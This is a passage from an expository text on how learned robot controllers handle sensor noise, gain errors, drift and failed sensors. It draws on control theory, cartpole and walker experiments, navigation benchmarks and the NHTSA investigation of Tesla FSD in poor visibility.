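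$$x_{t+1} = 1.5\,x_t - K(x_t + n_t) = (1.5-K)\,x_t - K n_t.$$

The robot stays upright only if $K$ lies between 0.5 and 2.5. A constant error of 1° makes it settle at a lean of $K/(K-0.5)$ degrees. An error that alternates between +1° and −1° makes it lean $K/(2.5-K)$ degrees to alternating sides.

| $K$ | Lean from a constant error of 1° | Lean from an error alternating by ±1° |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.0° | 0.3° |
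| 1.0 | 2.0° | 0.7° |
| 1.5 | 1.5° | 1.5° |
| 2.0 | 1.3° | 4.0° |
| 2.4 | 1.3° | 24° |

With a small $K$, the correction barely overcomes the tendency to fall, so a constant error shifts the balance point a long way. With a large $K$, the policy overshoots, and a fast error makes each overshoot worse. No choice of $K$ keeps both columns below 1.5°.

Random noise contains both slow and fast errors. Its effect is smallest at $K = 0.83$, where the typical lean is 1.12 times the noise. But this $K$ multiplies a constant bias by 2.5, so a policy tuned only for random noise can be a poor choice for a biased sensor.

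The hand that moves a fraction $k$ of the measured distance towards a cup is easier to control than the balancing robot, because it stays put when the policy does nothing. An alternating error of 1 cm puts the hand $k/(2-k)$ cm off target, which is 0.33 cm for $k = 0.5$ and 4 cm for $k = 1.6$. A constant error of 1 cm puts it exactly 1 cm off target whatever $k$ is. A cautious policy, with a small $k$, therefore avoids amplifying errors, which is impossible for the balancing robot.

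### The sensitivity functions

Engineers generalise this calculation by splitting an error into sine waves. A linear system can change the size and timing of a sine wave but not its frequency, so at each frequency the machine multiplies the command by a number $P(\zeta)$, and the controller multiplies the reading by a number $C(\zeta)$. The complex number $\zeta$ stands for the frequency, with $\zeta = 1$ for a constant signal and $\zeta = -1$ for one that alternates at every step.

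Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, add two outside influences, a push $r$ on the machine and sensor noise $n$. The true output is then $z = P\,(r - C(z+n))$, and solving for $z$ gives

$$z = P S\, r - T\, n, \qquad S = \frac{1}{1+PC}, \qquad T = \frac{PC}{1+PC}.$$

$S$ is the sensitivity function and $T$ is the complementary sensitivity function. Noise reaches the output through $T$. It enters at the reading and passes through the controller and then the machine, which gives the factor $PC$. Dividing by $1+PC$ accounts for later trips round the loop. For the balancing robot, $P = 1/(\zeta - 1.5)$ and $C = K$, and $T$ reproduces the table.

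Since $S + T = 1$, a controller can't make $S$ and $T$ both small at the same frequency. If $PC = 9$, then $S = 0.1$ and $T = 0.9$, so feedback removes nine-tenths of the effect of a push but lets nine-tenths of the noise through. If $PC = 0.1$, little noise gets through, but feedback hardly resists a push. The worst case is $PC$ near −1, where each correction arrives at the wrong moment and adds to the motion it should oppose. With $PC = -0.8$, $S$ is 5 and $T$ is −4, so the loop amplifies the effect of a push fivefold and the noise fourfold.

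The peak of $|T|$ over all frequencies is called its $H_\infty$ norm (read "H-infinity"). It is the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the root mean square of an error signal. Errors at frequencies away from the peak grow less and may shrink.

### A limit on every controller

The lowest possible peak of $T$ depends on the machine's poles and zeros. A pole $p$ is a factor by which one of the machine's natural motions grows or shrinks at each step without control. If $|p|$ is greater than 1, the pole is unstable and the motion grows until the machine falls or breaks. The balancing robot has an unstable pole at 1.5.

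Each zero $q$ is the growth factor of a motion that the sensor can't detect. If $|q|$ is greater than 1, the machine can move further and further from where it should be while the reading stays at zero. For example, a camera might measure only the position of a point four-fifths of the way up a pole balanced on a cart. The cart can slide left while the top of the pole tips right, so that the pole turns about the measured point and the reading doesn't change.

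For a machine with one unstable pole and one unstable zero, every linear controller that keeps the loop stable obeys

$$\max_{\text{frequencies}} |T| \;\ge\; \left|\frac{pq-1}{p-q}\right|.$$

The proof starts at $\zeta = p$, where the machine's response $P$ is infinite, so $T$ must equal 1. At $\zeta = q$ the response is zero, so $T$ is zero. Dividing $T$ by $(\zeta - q)/(q\zeta - 1)$ removes the zero at $q$ and leaves the peak unchanged, because this fraction has magnitude 1 at every real frequency. At $\zeta = p$ the quotient equals $(pq-1)/(p-q)$. Because the loop is stable, the maximum modulus principle from complex analysis implies that the peak over real frequencies is at least this large.

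When $p$ and $q$ are close together, the bound becomes very large. The falling motion is then almost the same as the motion the sensor cannot detect, so it barely changes the reading. The controller must respond strongly to that small change, and therefore also to any noise mixed with it.

By the same argument, a delay of $d$ steps between a command and its effect on the reading multiplies the bound by $|p|^d$. The simple loop has no unstable zero, but it has $p = 1.5$ and $d = 1$, so no value of $K$ brings the peak below 1.5.

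Xu and colleagues cite extensions of the bound to nonlinear and time-varying controllers, so it also applies to neural networks as long as the machine they control is nearly linear. A pole on a cart is nearly linear while its lean is small.

### The cartpole experiment

Xu and colleagues tested whether learned controllers run into this limit. They simulated a 1 kg cart that carried a 1 m, 0.1 kg pole and moved towards and away from a camera. They set the highest visible point on the pole at 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 or 0.7 m by hiding any part above it. The controller received only the distance to that point and had to work out the pole's angle and speed from how the distance changed.

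The distance came from the simulator's exact value, a depth camera, whose pixels record distance, or an ordinary colour camera. For each camera and height, a neural network learned from 40,000 images to estimate the distance. The typical error was 0.03 percent of the distance range with depth images and 0.25 percent with colour images. If the range is the full 1.6 m or so that the experiment allowed, these errors are about 0.5 mm and 4 mm.

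Each run started near the upright position and lasted up to 500 steps of 0.02 seconds. It ended early if the cart moved more than 0.6 m from the centre or the pole leaned more than 15°. The learner used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning method. It received the last 200 distance estimates as input and a reward of one point for each step completed. For comparison, Xu and colleagues also fitted a linear model to recorded data and used it to compute an $H_\infty$ controller, which minimises the worst-case amplification while allowing for errors in the model.

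The bound follows from the masses and lengths. The unstable pole is at

$$p = 1 + 0.02\sqrt{\frac{(1+0.1)\times 9.81}{1\times 1}} = 1.066,$$

so an uncontrolled lean doubles in about 0.22 seconds. With the highest visible point at height $\ell_0$, the unstable zero is at $q = 1 + 0.02\sqrt{9.81/(1-\ell_0)}$. At 0.8 m this is 1.140, and the bound is $0.215/0.074 = 2.9$. When the whole pole is visible there is no unstable zero, and the theorem requires only a peak of at least 1. The table gives the bound and the percentage of 100 test runs that lasted the full ten seconds.

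| Highest visible point | Bound on the peak of $T$ | SAC: exact | SAC: depth | SAC: colour | $H_\infty$: exact | $H_\infty$: depth | $H_\infty$: colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 58 | 76 | 66 | 35 |
| 0.9 m | 2.1 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 57 | 41 | 31 |
| 0.8 m | 2.9 | 100 | 69 | 0 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 m | 3.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hiding the top fifth of the pole did not harm SAC when it received exact readings, but lowered its success rate from 100 to 69 percent when it used depth images. With colour images, hiding only the top tenth lowered the success rate from 58 to 1 percent. Noise and missing information together therefore did more damage than either alone, as the theory predicts.

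The bound doesn't explain all of the failures. At 0.7 m, SAC failed even with no sensor noise to amplify. Xu and colleagues suggest that when control is this difficult, only nearly optimal policies survive long enough to earn a useful reward, so the learner has little to learn from. At 0.8 m, a controller that reached the bound would turn a 4 mm error into a movement of about 12 mm at the visible point, which by itself should not knock the pole over. The learned policies therefore probably amplified noise far more than the bound requires.

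The $H_\infty$ controller failed in a different way, balancing the pole perfectly from small initial leans but losing it almost immediately from larger ones. With depth images at 0.9 m, half its runs lasted no more than three steps, while at least a quarter lasted the full 500. It reached its best performance with fewer than 20,000 data points, whereas SAC needed more than 500,000. Xu and colleagues think a slightly richer model could handle larger leans while still using much less data than SAC.

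### An optimal controller with almost no margin

The noise bound assumes that the motor delivers exactly what the controller commands. Venkataraman and Seiler studied what happens to a learned policy when the motor's output differs from the command, using Doyle's 1978 example of an optimal controller with almost no gain margin.

Doyle's system is linear and has two state variables, both of which grow by 10.5 percent per step without control. The sensor measures only one of them. The objective is to minimize a weighted sum of squares of the state and the command, and the noise is Gaussian, so the standard solution is the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller. The controller combines a Kalman filter, which estimates the hidden state, with linear feedback on the estimate.

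The LQG controller has the best possible average performance, but the loop is stable only if the motor delivers between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times the commanded action, so a motor 0.1 percent too strong makes the system unstable. The filter predicts each new state from the command just sent to the motor. If the motor does something slightly different, the prediction is wrong and the feedback acts on that wrong estimate. A controller of this type that measures the whole state exactly needs no filter, and it provably tolerates large errors in motor strength.

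Venkataraman and Seiler then searched for a policy with four adjustable numbers, without using the LQG solution. They started from 30,000 random settings, improved each with 100 gradient steps, and kept the best. That policy's cost was 8.3 percent above the optimum, but the loop was stable only for gains between 0.9633 and 1.0109. The supply voltage alone can change the ROBOTIS servo's torque by about 6 percent, so a policy with these margins that works on a half-empty battery could fail on a full one.

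A second example is a simplified flexible aircraft, with one slow motion of the whole body and one fast vibration. The policy was too simple to represent the optimal controller, but in 25 repetitions its cost still came within about 20 percent of the optimum. Some of the resulting policies again had tiny margins, though others had comfortable ones, so a policy can be fragile even if it doesn't copy the optimal controller.

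Both searches used exact gradients, which Venkataraman and Seiler calculated from the system's equations. Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates gradients from noisy trial runs and may never get so close to the optimum. Stopping short of it could offer some protection, since the policy with 8.3 percent extra cost had a much wider margin than the optimal policy, though still too narrow to be useful.

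### Training with gain perturbations

Whether adding noise during training helps depends on the type of noise. In Doyle's example, stronger process noise makes the margins smaller, probably because a controller facing frequent large disturbances does better by reacting quickly to every reading, and it then tolerates less overreaction from the motor. Giving more weight to state errors in the reward also makes the margins smaller.

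Venkataraman and Seiler instead multiplied the command by a random factor $1+\delta$, with $\delta$ drawn uniformly from $-b$ to $b$. They tried values of $b$ up to 0.4 and repeated the training 20 times for each. Larger values of $b$ widened the stability margins but worsened performance. They found the same trade-off with the flexible aircraft. Process noise disturbs the machine from outside, while a gain error changes how the feedback loop responds, so training with process noise gives the controller no practice with gain errors.

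How often the factor changes also matters. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) distinguishes a perturbation that changes at every step from one that stays fixed for a given system, and notes that the first gives robustness mainly in an average sense. Suppose the hand with $k = 1.6$ has a gain error anywhere between −40 and +40 percent. If the error changes at every step, strong and weak movements offset each other, and the mean square distance to the cup halves at each step. If the error stays fixed during a run, the hand swings out of control whenever the error exceeds +25 percent, which happens in about one run in five. A trainer who redraws the gain at every step would therefore accept a policy that fails on many real robots.

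Recent theory covers fixed perturbations of this kind for the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the version of the problem where the controller observes the whole state. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) show in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* that sampling new systems at each gradient step gives better and more consistent controllers than reusing one fixed set. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) presents an algorithm that keeps the loop stable throughout training.

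Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, compare training on randomised systems with robust control, which designs a controller for the worst system consistent with the data. With plenty of data and a well-chosen range of systems, randomised training reaches the best possible rate of improvement. With little data, robust control does better because it can stabilise a system whose parameters are only roughly known. None of these results resolves Doyle's case, where the problem comes from an incomplete view of the state.

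### Gain margins on a real pendulum

Engineers can also measure a policy's gain margin and train for it directly. Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019), in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, multiply every command by a factor $\kappa$, run the system, and check whether it stays near its target. They use a binary search to find the largest and smallest $\kappa$ the policy tolerates in a small number of runs. They measure the delay margin the same way, by feeding the policy old readings. The method works for nonlinear policies and needs no model of the machine.

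They tested it on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to balance a rod hinged at its end. One training method maximised only performance. The other two optimised a trade-off between performance and either the delay margin or the lower gain margin (the tolerance for a weak motor). Each method produced five controllers in simulation, and each controller had five attempts on the real pendulum under each condition. The table gives the failure rates.

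| Condition | Performance only | With delay margin | With gain margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added disturbance | 80% | 32% | 0% |
| Noise on the motor voltage | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Noise on the encoder readings | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 g added to the rod | 100% | 84% | 0% |

The controllers trained for performance alone failed just as often without added noise as with it, so the main cause was probably the differences between the simulator and the real pendulum, with noise a minor cause. The 25 attempts in each cell came from only five controllers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 80 and 0 percent is too large to dismiss.

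Turchetta and colleagues also trained one controller of each kind directly on the pendulum. With 9 g added, the ordinary controller failed every time and the one with a gain margin never did. With 5 g added and noise in both the motor and the sensor, neither failed, and the ordinary controller scored slightly better. They caution that gain and delay margins may not fully describe the robustness of a strongly nonlinear system.

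### Larger learned controllers

A simulated humanoid controlled by a neural network can't be described by a pole and a zero, because the contacts between its feet and the ground make it strongly nonlinear. Researchers instead start two copies of the simulation in almost the same state and measure how fast they separate. If the gap changes roughly as $e^{\lambda t}$, $\lambda$ is the maximal Lyapunov exponent. The policy corrects small errors if $\lambda$ is negative, and the errors grow if it is positive.

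Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the initial torso angle of a simulated two-legged walker by 0.0005°, and the runs differed clearly after about 50 steps. On the cartpole, policies trained with SAC and a similar method, TD3, had negative exponents, meaning that small differences shrank over time. The reward explains much of this difference between the tasks. The cartpole earns points for staying in one place, so the policy learns to remove every deviation. The walker's reward depends on its height, posture and speed, but doesn't specify where each leg should be at a given moment.

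A policy with a positive exponent can still perform well, because two walkers that fall out of step with each other can both keep walking. Young and Pugeault (2026), *GIFT*, report that an SAC policy for the same walking task scored 976 out of 1,000 despite a positive exponent. On the humanoid, however, they report that the unstable motion often ended in a fall.

GIFT reduces this instability after ordinary training. It runs the trained policy from 128 starting states, keeps the run with the highest reward, and retrains the policy to follow that run. At each step, the policy gets a higher reward the closer it comes to the next point on the recorded path, measured across all the observations. For the SAC policy on the walking humanoid, the exponent fell from 0.192 to 0.003 per step, which means a small error doubles about every 200 steps instead of about every four. The score rose slightly,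 from 920 to 940.

The results were weaker with PPO, another common training method. On Walker Walk, the exponent did not fall and the average score dropped from 961 to 904. The PPO humanoids had low exponents from the start, but they scored less than 100 out of 1,000, so they had barely learned to stand and their stability means little. Each combination used only three training runs. The GIFT tests disturbed the state only once, at the start, so they don't measure how well the policies perform with a sensor that is noisy at every step.

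*Learning Perceptive Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2025) tested a large learned controller with continuous sensor noise, and the controller's performance declined gradually. When the noise rose from zero to the highest level tested, two of its four scores fell by about a fifth, and the other two, for which lower is better, rose by about 45 percent. With an older design, the first two scores fell by roughly 40 and 60 percent, and the other two about doubled. A humanoid falls about as quickly as a one-metre pole, but it usually has sensors for all its joint angles and its tilt, so it probably lacks the hidden motion that made the cartpole so sensitive.

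In many robots, the joint controllers provide part of the feedback and the policy provides the rest. Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, varied how strongly these controllers react to an angle error (stiffness) and how strongly they resist speed (damping). They found that a policy can make an arm behave stiffly with soft joint controllers or softly with stiff ones, so the joint settings alone don't determine how strongly the whole loop reacts.

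The best joint settings depended on the training method. Imitation worked best with soft, heavily damped joints, perhaps because a wrong target angle then produces only a small wrong torque. Reinforcement learning worked with any setting if the engineers retuned the training. But policies transferred less well from simulation to a real robot when the joints were stiff and heavily damped, so success in simulation did not show that the joint settings were safe.

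Another approach is to restrict training to policies that keep the loop stable. The method in *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires a controller that already stabilises the machine and an estimator that predicts each reading. A neural network receives the difference between the actual and predicted readings and adds a correction to the controller's command. The network's structure prevents its internal signals from growing without limit, and under certain conditions this makes the whole loop stable, whatever the network learns. If the machine is nonlinear and has sensors that don't measure its full state, outside disturbances can destroy the strongest kind of stability, in which any two runs with the same inputs converge. The paper proves a weaker guarantee for that case.

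## Drift, wear and failed sensors

A policy that works on a new robot can fail on the same robot a year later, because sensors and motors change with use. A sudden fault such as a broken cable is usually obvious, but a sagging camera mount changes the readings so slowly that no single one looks wrong, and the policy keeps acting on them as before.

### Gradual and sudden faults

Suppose the mount of the camera above the table sags, shifting the measured position of the cup by another 0.1 mm each day. The gripper opens 1 cm wider than the cup, which leaves 5 mm of room on either side, and the camera's random noise has a standard deviation of 2 mm. On the first day, the gripper misses about 1 percent of the time. The miss rate rises to 7 percent after 20 days, 31 percent after 40 days and 50 percent after 50 days. Every picture looks normal, and the first extra misses are easy to attribute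 to chance.

Other faults differ in how easily a person or a program can spot them.

| Fault | Usual effect | Visible in one reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted camera mount | bias in every measured position | no |
| Dust or grease on a lens | blur or low contrast in part of the image | often |
| Scratched lens | stray light across the image | only when light hits the scratch |
| Dead pixel | one pixel stays black | yes, against a bright background |
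| Ageing lidar laser | dark and distant objects disappear | no |
| Worn motor or gears | weaker movement, more play | no |
| Broken cable | no data, or a reading of zero | usually |
| Frozen sensor | the last value repeats | no |

A lidar measures distance by timing the reflection of a laser pulse. The amount of light returning from a wall falls with the square of its distance, so if the laser loses 20 percent of its power, the maximum distance at which the lidar can detect the wall falls to $\sqrt{0.8}$, or 89 percent, of what it was, for example from 100 m to 89 m. The lidar still measures distances to nearer walls correctly, so a test in a small workshop would not reveal the problem.

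Motor wear can make a joint move less than commanded without making any reading wrong. If a joint moves 2.5° after a command to move 3°, the encoder correctly reports 2.5°. Detecting the loss requires comparing the measured movement with the command.

A frozen sensor is especially dangerous in a closed loop. Suppose a robot hand moves half the measured distance to a cup at each step, and the reading freezes when the cup is 4 cm away. The policy then commands another 2 cm at every step, so the hand reaches the cup after two steps and is 16 cm past it after ten. If the reading had dropped to zero instead, the hand would have stopped, because a distance of zero means it has arrived. On a lidar, however, a reading of zero means an obstacle is touching the robot, and the maximum reading means the way is clear. An engineer deciding what the software should report after a failure therefore has to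 know how the policy will react to that value.

Timestamps on each reading make dropouts and old data easy to detect. A noisy sensor that returns exactly the same number many times in a row has probably frozen, but this rule fails for an encoder on a joint at rest. A program can detect smaller faults only by comparing the readings with a prediction, which is the basis of statistical fault detection.

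### Simulated walkers with a stuck sensor

An early test of stuck sensors comes from Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*. They compared learned policies with a very simple controller on five simulated bodies in MuJoCo. The simple controller moves each joint $i$ back and forth along a sine wave,

$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin\left(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i\right) + b_i,$$

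where $q_i$ is the target angle, $a_i$ the size of the swing, $b_i$ its centre and $\varphi_i$ its timing relative to the other joints. The phase $\theta_i$ advances at one speed during one half of the cycle and at another during the other half. A search algorithm tunes these settings, about a dozen numbers in all. The controller is open-loop, which means that it sends the same commands whatever the agent observes.

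Raffin and colleagues corrupted only the first number in the observation, which gives the position of a point on the body. They fixed it at zero in one test and at five in another. With all sensors working, policies trained with SAC beat the open-loop controller on every body except the swimmer. With one sensor stuck, the SAC policies' performance fell quickly. Policies trained with PPO or with a method that searches for simple linear policies also got worse, but by less.

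The failed sensor carried little information that the task required. When Raffin and colleagues trained SAC with random noise on that sensor (standard deviation 0.2), the policy learned to ignore it and handled noise much better. The original policies had learned to react to the sensor, and training never penalised this because the readings were always correct. A constant reading of five was probably also far from any value seen in training, so training had done little to shape the policies' response to it.

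The open-loop controller scored the same with and without the failures because it sets its target angles without using sensor readings. The joint controllers that receive these targets do need angle readings, but the test did not alter those readings. The *LIBERO-RIG* results showed that errors at that level can do far more damage. The open-loop controller also performed worse when random pushes disturbed the body, because it could not react to them.

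Raffin and colleagues also ran both kinds of controller on a real four-legged robot whose sensors all worked. The robot was about the size of a cat and had springs between its motors and legs.

| Controller | Speed in simulation | Speed on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Open-loop | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

The SAC policy sent rapidly changing commands, which made the robot jerk instead of walk. The simulator left out the dynamics of the motors, and training included no random variation, so this was a hard test for SAC and the result is weak evidence about policies trained with better simulators. According to Raffin and colleagues, such commands increase wear and can damage the motors, so how fast a robot wears out depends partly on its policy.

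### Navigation with lidar noise and camera blackouts

A stuck sensor gives the policy a steady input, but other sensors fail in some places and work in others. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of failure with a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a goal in a 10 m by 10 m maze without hitting anything. The robot received the exact distance and direction of the goal, along with 20 lidar distances covering the half-circle in front of it. The maze contained a square zone, in a new place for each run, where Gaussian noise of up to several metres corrupted every lidar distance.

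Policies trained without such zones got much worse as the zone grew. With a 7 m wide zone, which covers about half the maze, the success rate fell from 87.2 to 51.4 percent for TD3 and from 83.0 to 35.2 percent for PPO. Training PPO with 3 m wide zones raised its success rate with the 7 m zone to 54.0 percent, but lowered it to 68.0 percent when the lidar worked everywhere.

Wisniewski and colleagues then plotted the paths of 100 runs for each of two PPO policies, which shows how the runs ended.

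| Training | Test | Reached the goal | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| No noise | 7 m noise zone | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| 3 m noise zones | No noise | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| 3 m noise zones | 7 m noise zone | 49 | 51 | 0 |

Training with noise nearly doubled the policy's successes in the large zone, but it also doubled the number of crashes. The policy trained without noise tended to stand still inside the zone until time ran out, while the policy trained with noise kept driving without usable readings.

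The reward explains why. A run could last 50 steps. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, a crash cost 1 point, and every other step cost 0.02. Suppose a robot reaches the edge of a noise zone after 10 steps, with the goal another 10 steps away. If it stands still for the remaining 40 steps, it loses 0.8 points. If it drives on and succeeds with probability $p$, it can expect about

$$p - (1-p) - 0.2 = 2p - 1.2$$

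points, which is better than −0.8 as soon as $p$ exceeds 0.2. It therefore pays to drive on even if four attempts in five end in a crash. If a crash cost 10 points instead of 1, driving on would pay only above a success probability of about 85 percent. Wisniewski and colleagues likewise trace the risky behaviour to the reward, under which a crash costs about as much as running out of time.

TD3, by contrast, did best at every zone size when trained without noise. Training with noise made it worse even in the conditions that training was meant to prepare it for. The study doesn't explain why the two methods differed.

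In a second set of experiments, the robot had only a camera, and the image turned black inside the zone. The goal was always in the centre of the maze to make the task learnable. Two of the four methods had a memory of earlier observations: PPO with a recurrent network, and DreamerV3, which learns a model of its surroundings. The table gives success rates on maps without blackouts and with a blackout zone 3 m wide.

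| Method | Trained without blackouts: clear map | Trained with blackouts: clear map | Trained with blackouts: 3 m zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 90.8% | 86.4% | 80.6% |
| TD3 | 88.8% | 82.4% | 73.2% |
| PPO | 71.6% | 71.0% | 69.2% |
| PPO with memory | 82.2% | 72.4% | 58.6% |

Memory alone was not enough, although a robot with memory could in principle remember where the goal was before the picture went dark. DreamerV3 did best, but PPO with memory did worst in the blackout zone.

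To test how the policies behaved during blackouts, Wisniewski and colleagues removed all obstacles and placed a 3 m blackout zone around the goal. PPO trained without blackouts reached the goal in 5 of 100 runs, because the robot usually stopped when the picture went black. PPO trained with blackouts reached it in 75 of 100. In those runs the robot drove in circles until it hit the goal by chance, which would be dangerous among obstacles.

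A black image is one of the easiest sensor failures to detect, and a few lines of ordinary software could have made the robot stop or back out. Such a rule would have avoided many of the crashes here, which is a reason to program the response to a total outage rather than leave it to training.

### Camera-based driving in glare, fog and dust

Evidence from machines in everyday use is much harder to find, because companies rarely publish how their sensors degrade. One source is an investigation of Tesla by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. FSD relies only on cameras to perceive the road. The investigation covers temporary conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust, not worn or broken cameras, but the problem is similar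 because the images become less informative and the system has to detect this in time.

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and introduced software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Full Self-Driving (FSD) in October 2024 after four reported crashes. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed that evaluation on 18 March 2026, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA writes that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. NHTSA learned of further crashes in similar conditions from Tesla's answers, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

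A car travelling at 25 m per second covers 37.5 m while its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and then needs about another 45 m to stop if it decelerates at 7 m per second squared. To stop before hitting a stationary obstacle, the driver needs a warning more than three seconds before the car would reach it at that speed.

NHTSA has not yet concluded from these observations that the cars are defective. The summary says the data "raise concerns" about the system, and later correspondence still refers to an "alleged defect". NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that this step is required before the agency can seek a recall. It adds that the analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles and that NHTSA was examining six more crashes for a possible connection.

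Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When NHTSA closed the first stage of its investigation, it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, so Tesla's claim remained unconfirmed. Tesla has also said publicly that direct photon counting, its new way of processing the camera signal, eliminates the loss of vision caused by glare.

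In the latest public step of the case, NHTSA sent a letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), on 2 July, with answers due by 12 August. No recall or decision to close the case had become public by early October. NHTSA asked for the times between the first loss of visibility, the system's recognition of it and the warning to the driver. It also asked how often the detection software raised false alarms and how often it missed a real problem. A more sensitive detector misses fewer problems and warns earlier, but it also raises more false alarms.

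As part of its investigation, NHTSA wants to know why Tesla changed the message that warns drivers when FSD has degraded. In 2024, the company changed the message's colour from red to yellow and removed the chime. The agency notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities. In its letter, NHTSA also cites a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, stating that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and asks whether this matches what the system can do.

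Without knowing the distance driven in poor visibility, we can't tell from nine crashes how often FSD fails in those conditions, or whether it fails more often than human drivers do. Tesla also told NHTSA that gaps in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. The cases do show that warnings can come too late on public roads, where a driver is supposed to be the backup.

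### Adapting to changed hardware

A policy with enough memory can sometimes work out what has changed in its own hardware and compensate. Suppose a worn motor carries out only a fraction $c$ of each commanded movement $a_t$, and the measured movement is $m_t = c\,a_t + n_t$ with random noise $n_t$ of standard deviation $\sigma$. The best estimate of $c$ from recent movements, and its typical error, are

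$$\hat c = \frac{\sum_t a_t m_t}{\sum_t a_t^2}, \qquad \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}}.$$

With 25 commands of 1 cm each and noise of 0.2 cm, the typical error in the estimated motor strength is 0.04. A motor at 70 percent strength is then easy to tell from a healthy one, and the policy can divide its commands by 0.7. If the commands are only 0.1 cm each, the typical error is 0.4 and the estimate is nearly useless.

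The calculation also can't distinguish an encoder fault from a motor fault. An encoder that under-reports every movement by 10 percent produces the same numbers as a motor that moves 10 percent too little. If the encoder is at fault but the policy compensates as if the motor were, it will command 11 percent more movement and move the hand too far. A second sensor, such as a camera, can show which one is faulty.

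A legged robot has a dozen or more motors, and its movement also depends on its load and on the ground, so there is no such simple formula. In 2021, Kumar and colleagues introduced a widely used learned version called Rapid Motor Adaptation. Training has two stages, both in simulation. In the first, the policy receives a short list of numbers, $z$, that a second network computes from facts known only to the simulator, such as motor strength, load and friction. In the second stage, another network, $\phi$, learns to estimate $z$ from what a real robot can record, namely its recent observations $o$ and actions $a$:

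$$\hat z_t = \phi(o_{t-H}, a_{t-H}, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t, a_{t-1}, \hat z_t).$$

The history covers about half a second. Since the simulator provides the correct $z$, training can reduce the difference between $\hat z$ and $z$ directly. The practice runs for this stage use the policy with the estimated $\hat z$, so $\phi$, like a DAgger learner, trains on the situations that its own errors lead to. Both networks stay fixed on the real robot. It adapts only through changes in $\hat z$, which take a fraction of a second and require no further training.

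In simulated tests with conditions slightly beyond the training range, Kumar and colleagues' four-legged robot succeeded in about 74 percent of attempts. A policy trained on the same conditions without an estimate of $z$ succeeded in about 62 percent, and one given the true $z$ succeeded in about 76 percent. The tests varied ground, load and motors together, so they don't show how much of the gain came from compensating for weak motors. Training varied motor strength by only 10 percent in either direction, far less than a badly worn or failed motor would lose.

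Outside the training range, the network's estimate of motor strength can be wrong. Suppose a network trained only on motors between 90 and 110 percent strength is used with one at 60 percent and outputs the nearest value in its range, 90. The policy then raises its commands by 11 percent, and the motor delivers 67 percent of the intended movement. This merely slows a hand reaching for a cup, but a walking robot that puts its foot down too late may fall. The estimate may also be much worse than the nearest value, because training does not constrain the network's output for histories unlike those in the training data.

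Even a perfect estimate can't restore lost strength. If the arm needs 8 newton-metres to hold a load and the ROBOTIS servo has lost 30 percent of its 10.6 newton-metres of stall torque, only 7.4 are left, and the arm will drop the load no matter what the policy commands. A robot with a dead motor has to do the task differently, for instance by walking without one leg.

Nagabandi and colleagues (2018) handled disabled joints by letting the robot keep learning. Their system uses a network to predict the result of each action. It adjusts the network's weights to fit the last few moments of experience, then plans with the updated predictions. A simulated runner practised with one joint disabled at a time, then adapted to the loss of a joint that had always worked in training. After losing a leg, a small six-legged robot followed its path more accurately with this system than with a fixed prediction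 network, although its training data came only from the intact robot on different surfaces.

Cully and colleagues (2015) enabled a damaged six-legged robot to find a new gait without diagnosing the damage. Before deployment, they used a simulation of the undamaged robot to build a collection of about 13,000 gaits. After damage, such as a missing or unpowered leg, the robot tried a promising gait, measured how fast it walked, and used the result to choose the next one. It usually found a working gait within two minutes. The method needs no examples of damage in advance, but the robot must be able to try several bad gaits safely. This is reasonable for a small six-legged robot, but much less so for a humanoid that may fall on the first attempt.

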